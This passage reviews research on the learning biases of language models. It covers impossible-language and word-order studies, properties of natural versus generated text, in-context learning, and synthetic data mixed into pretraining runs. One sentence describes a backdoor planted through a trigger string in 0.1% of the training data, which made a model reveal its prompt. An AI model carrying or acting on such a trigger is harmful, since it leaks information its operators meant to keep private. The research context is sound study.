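Shuffled text is unlike anything people speak, so a finer test changes one feature that varies among human languages and checks whether models prefer the common option. Word order is a natural choice because many of its features are correlated across languages. Languages that put the verb before the object, such as English, usually have prepositions ("in the house"), while languages that put the object before the verb, such as Japanese, usually have postpositions (the equivalent of "the house in"). Joseph Greenberg listed many such tendencies in 1963, and linguists call languages that follow them *harmonic*.

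Ravfogel, Goldberg and Linzen (2019) rearranged parsed sentences from the Penn Treebank to make versions of English with each of the six possible orders of subject, verb and object. They trained recurrent networks to predict the form of the verb. The networks did better with subject-verb-object order than with subject-object-verb order, which suggests a bias toward recent words. Yet subject-object-verb order is at least as common as subject-verb-object order among human languages.

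Editing real sentences can introduce errors, so White and Cotterell (2021) generated text from invented probabilistic context-free grammars (PCFGs), which have weighted rewrite rules. Their grammars had six switches that each reversed the order of one kind of phrase, giving 64 word orders. Every version used the same trees and vocabulary, so a difference in loss could be attributed to word order. Loss varied little across the orders for LSTMs and clearly varied for transformers, but the transformers' pattern did not match the tendencies of human languages.

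Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) then tested models with more human-like constraints, such as limited memory or a built-in method of parsing. Common word orders did tend to have lower perplexity under these models. The contrast suggests that an ordinary transformer may lack some of the limits that shape human languages, including difficulty remembering distant words.

Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues returned to natural text in *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?* (2025), altering one harmonic pattern at a time. They made five versions each of English and Japanese, including one that swapped adpositions (prepositions or postpositions) with their noun phrases and another that swapped verbs with their objects. Using both languages helps separate a preference for harmony from a general preference for a particular order, such as verbs first. They trained GPT-2 and a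 BERT-like model on 100 million words of each version, with three seeds.

Final perplexities were similar, and only English with verbs and objects swapped was significantly harder than its control. Over the whole of training, the natural version was significantly easier in all five English comparisons but in none of the five Japanese ones.

A more targeted test compared the probabilities the models assigned to pairs of sentences that differed only in the altered word order. All the models learned to assign higher probability to the order they were trained on, but the models trained on natural text were significantly more accurate in all ten comparisons. On BLiMP and its Japanese counterpart, which test other grammatical knowledge, the natural-text models were more accurate in six.

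These significance tests are less decisive than they look because they treat 12 checkpoints from one training run as separate observations. The altered text also contained mistakes that the natural text did not. Annotators who checked the English version with verbs and objects swapped found that only about 74% of the program's swaps were correct. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that such mistakes could explain part or all of the gap. The similar final perplexities are some evidence, though not decisive, that the mistakes don't explain all of it. Xu and colleagues' 2026 published version draws the same main conclusion, that models learn implausible word orders more slowly but eventually do about as well on some measures.

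Yang and colleagues examined noun phrases in English, Chinese, Italian and Portuguese. They rearranged phrases such as "the three fantastically interesting books" into five orders, two of which no known language uses. One of these two gives "books three the fantastically interesting". Perplexity did not distinguish the unattested orders from the attested ones, and it was usually slightly lower for all five altered versions than for the natural text. The altered text was probably more predictable because each version used one order throughout, while real languages have exceptions, such as "a beautiful five days".

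Yang and colleagues also compared how often each model preferred the word order of its own training language when shown the same sentence in both orders. Models trained on the two unattested orders did worse on this test than models of natural text in all four languages. In English and Chinese, models trained on the three attested orders also did worse than models of natural text, even though one of these orders was the usual English and Chinese order applied without exceptions. So for those two languages, the score reflects something besides how common an order is.

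Across these studies, the learning biases of ordinary transformers only weakly match how common different word orders are in human languages, and mainly on tests that target the altered feature. White and Cotterell's comparison, the most systematic, found no match.

### From models to people

The experiments directly measure what a particular architecture learns from a particular amount of text, so any conclusion about people needs further argument. For models the size of GPT-2, there is good evidence of a bias toward local structure but much weaker evidence of a bias toward possible languages as such.

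Xu and colleagues argue that the design of transformers is not specific to language, because they also work well on images and protein sequences. If transformers still learn harmonic languages faster, then a learner can have this preference without a language-specific bias, and people might have it for similarly general reasons. This is only a possibility, and people may still have a language-specific bias. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* disputes the premise that neural networks are free of relevant biases.

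If a model lacked a human-like preference, that would not establish a universal grammar either, because the preference in people could come from general limits on memory or attention that the model doesn't have. The frequency of a word order also depends on things other than learning, such as how efficiently it conveys information and which languages happened to spread.

*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) argues that a model learning grammar from text alone is evidence against the claim that such learning is impossible in principle. It adds that to find out how children learn grammar, researchers would need experiments that control the model's input and how it learns, based on what is known about child development.

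Comparable evidence about people is limited because nobody can ethically raise children on an impossible language. In an early study from 1993, researchers taught Christopher, a man with an exceptional talent for languages, both Berber and Epun, an invented language with impossible rules. Hunter notes that adults may learn a counting rule in a short experiment by treating it as a puzzle, which would not make the rule possible in a native language. There is more human evidence on word order. Experiments with small artificial languages have found a preference for harmonic orders in English-speaking adults and children, and in speakers of languages that are not harmonic themselves.

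Kallini and Potts accept that results from models do not automatically transfer to people. They propose using models as tools, with explicit hypotheses that link a property of the model to human cognition. For example, if human memory limits favor local dependencies, then restricting a model's access to earlier text should make its preferences more human-like. They also reject a strict division between learning a language and failing to learn it, whereas the original claim concerns languages that a child could never acquire.

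*When transformers learn "impossible" languages, what do they learn?* (Janarthan, Haley and Goldwater, 2026) tested two such links using GPT-2-style models trained on altered English. If learners cannot detect the grammar of impossible languages, models should do badly at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. But their accuracy on this test declined only gradually as the language became less local. If learners instead cannot produce these languages well, models should struggle to write them. As predicted, they generated far fewer good sentences at longer lengths than models trained on ordinary English.

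Janarthan and colleagues suggest that impossible languages may be absent because each generation would pass them on badly. Chomsky's followers usually have a different explanation in mind. According to Hunter, they think a language with counting rules would never arise in a child's mind, so there would be nothing to pass on. Training a model on a finished corpus of such a language can test how well the language would survive, but not whether a child would ever arrive at it.

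## What generated data lacks and whether findings carry over

Researchers can calculate the correct predictions for generated text because they leave out most of what makes natural text complicated. If something they leave out affects how models learn, a finding may hold for models trained on generated text but not for models trained on natural text.

### Six properties of natural text

Most generators lack several of these properties:

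| Property | A way to measure it | Typical generated data |
|---|---|---|
| Skewed word frequencies | The exponent $\alpha$ if the word of rank $r$ has a frequency proportional to $1/r^{\alpha}$ (a *Zipfian* distribution) | Near 0, with all symbols about equally common |
| Bursts of repeated topics | How often a word appears, on average, in the documents that contain it | Little more than chance would give |
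| Long-range correlations | How fast the correlation between two words falls with distance | Exponentially fast in a Markov chain |
| Meaning shared across contexts | How often something other than its usual partner follows a familiar word | Almost never, or almost always |
| Uneven repetition of facts | The spread in the number of exposures per fact | The same number for every fact |
| Many skills in one stream | The share of tokens that train each skill | 100% for a single skill |

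Natural languages have a Zipf exponent of about 1, so the most common word is roughly ten times as frequent as the tenth.

Correlations in natural text also extend much further than in a Markov chain. In the two-symbol chain that repeats its last symbol with probability 0.9, the correlation between symbols $d$ places apart is $0.8^d$, which is 0.11 at a distance of 10 and less than one in a billion at 100. In natural text, correlations fall more like a power of the distance. If they fell as $1/\sqrt{d}$, for example, they would be 0.32 at a distance of 10 and 0.10 at 100. Grammars with deep trees come closer to natural text in this respect. The path through the tree between two tokens grows only with the logarithm of their distance, so losing a fixed share of the correlation at each step along the path produces a power law.

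*The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) separates two forms of repetition. A word or fact can recur within one context, or it can be overrepresented across the whole corpus, as the biographies of famous people are. For the second form, the number of copies matters as well as the share of the corpus that is repeated. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) kept repeated documents at 10% of the tokens and varied only the number of copies of each. Loss was highest at an intermediate number of copies, where the largest model did only as well as a model trained without repetition on about two-thirds of the compute. Generated data that repeats every fact equally often tests only one number of copies.

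### How burstiness and skew changed what a model learned

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, showed that the distributional properties of training data can determine which of two strategies a model learns. Each training sequence contained eight images of handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and then a ninth image whose label the transformer had to predict. Each character kept the same label throughout training.

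In *bursty* sequences, the ninth character also appeared three times among the first eight. The model could therefore get the right label either by finding it in the sequence, which is in-context learning, or by recalling it from its weights, which the paper calls *in-weights learning*. In the other sequences, the team drew characters at random, so the context rarely helped.

Two tests distinguished the strategies. One used new characters with labels reassigned in each sequence, so the model had to use the context. The other used familiar characters that did not appear in the context, so the model had to use its weights.

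Increasing the share of bursty sequences improved in-context learning and weakened in-weights learning. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer, had the same effects. In-context learning required both burstiness and a large number of characters. It also improved when a character could have different labels in different sequences, much as a word can have several meanings.

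When all characters were equally common, no model was good at both remembering labels from training and learning new ones from context. Chan and colleagues then used 12,800 characters with Zipfian frequencies. With an exponent near 1, the models learned the labels of the ten most common characters and could still learn new characters from context. At that exponent, the top ten account for about 29% of all draws, compared with less than 0.1% when all characters are equally common. Higher exponents weakened in-context learning. The best exponent matches that of natural language, but Chan and colleagues call this a coincidence and note that it may depend on the training setup.

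### Later work on repetition

*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) explains part of this trade-off mathematically, using simplified attention-only transformers. These models can predict the word after "Alan" in two ways. An induction head copies the word that followed an earlier "Alan", while a lookup in the weights always gives "Turing", the word that usually follows.

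Suppose a share $f_r$ of words are so rare that the model cannot memorize their partners, and that a common word has an unusual partner with probability $f_v$. Once the lookup works, it handles all the other cases, which then give the induction head almost nothing to learn from. The training signal for the induction head shrinks to a fraction

$$f_r+(1-f_r)f_v$$

of what it would be without the lookup. If both shares are 0.1, the fraction is 0.19. Burstiness has the opposite effect. In a long context, doubling the number of times the relevant pair appears doubles the signal.

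In the Markov-chain experiments that used a new transition matrix for every sequence, memorizing partners was useless, so the fraction was effectively 1. These experiments probably make in-context learning look easier to acquire than it is on natural text. However, the formula applies when the lookup comes first, as it did in Musat and colleagues' experiments. Some of Chan and colleagues' models began with in-context learning, then moved toward in-weights learning, as did some models that Park and colleagues trained on a limited set of chains.

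In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) trained small versions of GPT-2 on passages of web text selected by whether a pair of neighboring tokens occurred more than once. No induction heads formed when only 30% of the passages contained a repeated pair, and higher shares produced stronger heads. In their experiments with generated text, whether induction heads formed depended mainly on how often pairs recurred and how reliably the first token predicted the second. The shape of the frequency distribution mattered only in borderline cases, so skew seems less important for forming induction heads than it was for combining the two strategies in Chan and colleagues' models.

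Natural text has plenty of exact repetition. *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling* (2025) reports many repeated sequences of up to 20 tokens within single 2,048-token windows of Wikipedia and web text.

Repetition does not explain every kind of in-context learning. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025), Şahin, Feucht and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on natural text but excluded from the loss the 31.7% of tokens that an induction head could have predicted. After 5,000 steps, the model could continue a repeated random sequence only 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model. Excluding the same number of randomly chosen tokens had almost no effect.

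The team also tested both models on 34 tasks that require an answer from outside the prompt, such as naming the capital of Egypt after seeing the capitals of Greece and China. At the end of training, the model trained with less copying averaged 19.5% on these tasks, and the ordinary model averaged 20.6%. When the team excluded prompts that happened to include the correct answer in an example, the model trained with less copying scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. Chan and colleagues' test only requires finding a label in the context, so their findings may not extend to tasks like these.

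### Inserting generated data into an ordinary training run

A more direct test of whether findings carry over is to mix generated data into natural text and check whether the earlier results reappear. *Train Once, Answer All* describes ten such experiments in a single training run. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 210 billion tokens, mostly web text. The experiments changed 1.8% of those tokens. A baseline model started from the same weights and was trained on the same data in the same order, without the changes.

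One experiment inserted 500,000 iGSM problems with at most 10 operations, which made up 0.09% of the tokens. These are the two models' accuracies on new problems, where guessing would give 4.3%:

| Operations | With iGSM problems | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | 39.2% |
| 2 | 78.9% | 16.4% |
| 5 | 51.5% | 5.8% |
| 8 | 19.1% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 4.8% |
| 11 | 7.2% | 4.6% |
| 12 | 6.4% | 2.6% |

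The model did slightly better than the baseline even on problems longer than any it had trained on, so in that sense the original finding reappeared, but much more weakly. GPT-2 models trained only on iGSM solved at least 99% of new problems of the lengths they had trained on, whereas this model solved 9.1% of the longest ones. These scores also seem to count only final answers, not the steps.

Model size mattered more than in the original experiments. A model with 179 million parameters did poorly even on one-operation problems, although a GPT-2 model of about 100 million parameters had learned to solve far longer ones when trained only on such problems. A model with 546 million parameters learned from the inserted problems. The smallest model may have lacked the capacity to learn the skill alongside the rest of the text, or 180 million tokens of problems may have been too few.

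Another experiment inserted reworded versions of four invented texts into the training data. Every 1,000 steps, a program tested the model on the facts in these texts and adjusted how often they appeared. By the end, the model had trained on about 6.5 million tokens for each text and answered 25% of the questions about them correctly. The token count is not the minimum needed for that score, because the program inserted fewer copies whenever the model was ahead of a preset target.

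Five of the ten experiments repeated earlier studies, and all five succeeded. For example, putting benchmark questions and their answers into the training data 144 times raised accuracy on those questions by 19 percentage points, while four repetitions raised it by about 1 point. The model also learned to reveal its prompt when given a trigger string that had been planted in 0.1% of the data. These results show that several experiments can share a training run, but the earlier findings already came from models of natural text. Only the iGSM experiment tests a finding from purely generated data.

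Sharing a training run makes sense only if the experiments do not affect one another. To check this, the researchers continued training a partly trained model for 100 steps with about 1% of the data replaced by one experiment's data. They did this for each experiment in turn, measuring the outcomes of all the experiments each time. No experiment significantly affected another's outcome. The same method did detect known links between benchmarks. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points.

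The full run's validation loss was also close to the baseline's, at 2.6100 against 2.6088. Still, 100 steps may be too few to reveal interactions that develop slowly. The check also could not cover an experiment on reproducing unseen texts, because that experiment required the texts to be absent from the whole run.

Inserted data can have a much larger effect when it trains a skill that ordinary text rarely requires. In *From Copying to Composition* (2026), a pretrained model with 1.7 billion parameters tended to copy an ending from the prompt when it should have worked out a new one. Further training on a mixture with 3% synthetic exercises quickly reversed this tendency, but training on natural passages that define a term and later use it failed to reverse it even after 1 billion tokens.

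### Rewording web text at scale

Knowledge augmentation, which made facts about invented people easier to retrieve, has had the largest practical test. Developers now use language models to reword web documents for pretraining, and Allen-Zhu describes one such corpus, Nemotron-CC, as an application of this method.

In Nvidia's results, which Allen-Zhu cites, 8-billion-parameter models trained on 1 trillion tokens of Nemotron-CC averaged 3 points higher across benchmarks than models trained on DCLM, and 7 points higher than models trained on FineWeb-Edu. Unlike Nemotron-CC, the other two corpora contain filtered web text that has not been reworded. But the three corpora also use different filters, so we cannot tell from this comparison how much of the difference comes from rewording.

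Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, largely removed filtering as a difference between the synthetic data and the baseline. They had a 7-billion-parameter model rewrite documents from an unfiltered web crawl and used the same crawl as the baseline. They did more than 1,000 training runs, with models of up to 3 billion parameters and up to 200 billion tokens.

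Training on reworded text alone was no faster than training on the original crawl. A mixture of one-third reworded and two-thirds original text reached the same validation loss 5 to 10 times faster at larger data budgets. Vocabulary may partly explain this. Words that were common in the test text but rare in the training data raised the loss, and the crawl covered more words than the synthetic text. But vocabulary coverage cannot be the whole explanation, because the crawl matched the test text most closely and still did worse than the mixture.

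The DatologyAI team (2025), in *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining*, compared benchmark scores. The baseline was RedPajama, a lightly filtered web corpus. In the other runs, 40% of the tokens were synthetic and the rest came from RedPajama:

| Synthetic part | 1 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 180 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.7% | 53.5% |
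| RedPajama documents reworded as questions and answers | 52.5% | 55.3% |
| Filtered documents reworded in several styles, from Nemotron-CC | 54.3% | 58.8% |

Rewording without extra filtering added 1.8 points at both sizes. Switching to the Nemotron-CC text added another 1.8 points at one size and 3.5 at the other, but the switch changed both the filtering and the variety of styles. DatologyAI sells data curation, and these runs served as baselines for its own synthetic data, which scored higher.

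The two studies suggest that rewording helps even without filtering, as long as the model also sees original text. They are weaker evidence for the explanation from the biographies, because neither comparison varies how many wordings of each document the model sees or tests whether it can recall the facts. The gain on benchmarks could also come from the question-and-answer format, which resembles the tests. A more direct test would keep the source documents fixed, vary the number of wordings and measure how well the model recalls the facts.

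### Choosing a generator to get a result

A general objection to this research is that researchers can choose a generator that produces the result they want. In Chan and colleagues' experiments, recurrent networks never did better than chance at in-context learning, while transformers of the same size succeeded. LSTMs outperformed transformers on data from Xie and colleagues' generator. Results from either generator alone would have supported a confident claim about which architecture learns better from context. Such selection can happen without dishonesty, because researchers are more likely to publish a generator that gives interesting results.

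One way to check whether a result depends on the generator's settings is to vary them until the result fails. Park and colleagues varied the number of Markov chains and found where models switch from retrieval to inference. Such a boundary is harder to produce by choosing convenient settings than a single result is, and it suggests what to measure in natural text.

Researchers can also add natural features one at a time. When Gu and colleagues mixed biographies with web text instead of junk text, extra exposures often stopped helping. But features can interact. Chan and colleagues' models needed both burstiness and many rare characters, so an experiment that added only one of these would have wrongly suggested that the added feature had no effect. Six features that are each present or absent give 64 combinations to test.

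The most convincing way to show that a finding from generated data carries over is to predict the result of a large run on natural text before the run. The predictions about Canon layers mostly held in such runs, though it is unclear whether all of them were made beforehand. Other findings have held up less well. For example, the gains from pre-pretraining disappeared in compute-matched tests.

Failed predictions can be hard to interpret. Allen-Zhu argues that small synthetic tasks sometimes reveal differences between architectures better than natural text does, since even the largest runs on web text could not reliably rank the architectures on two-step questions. This is a reasonable criticism of the benchmarks, but it could also be used to excuse any failed prediction. To prevent that, researchers would have to specify in advance which measurement should change, by how much, and at what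 scale.
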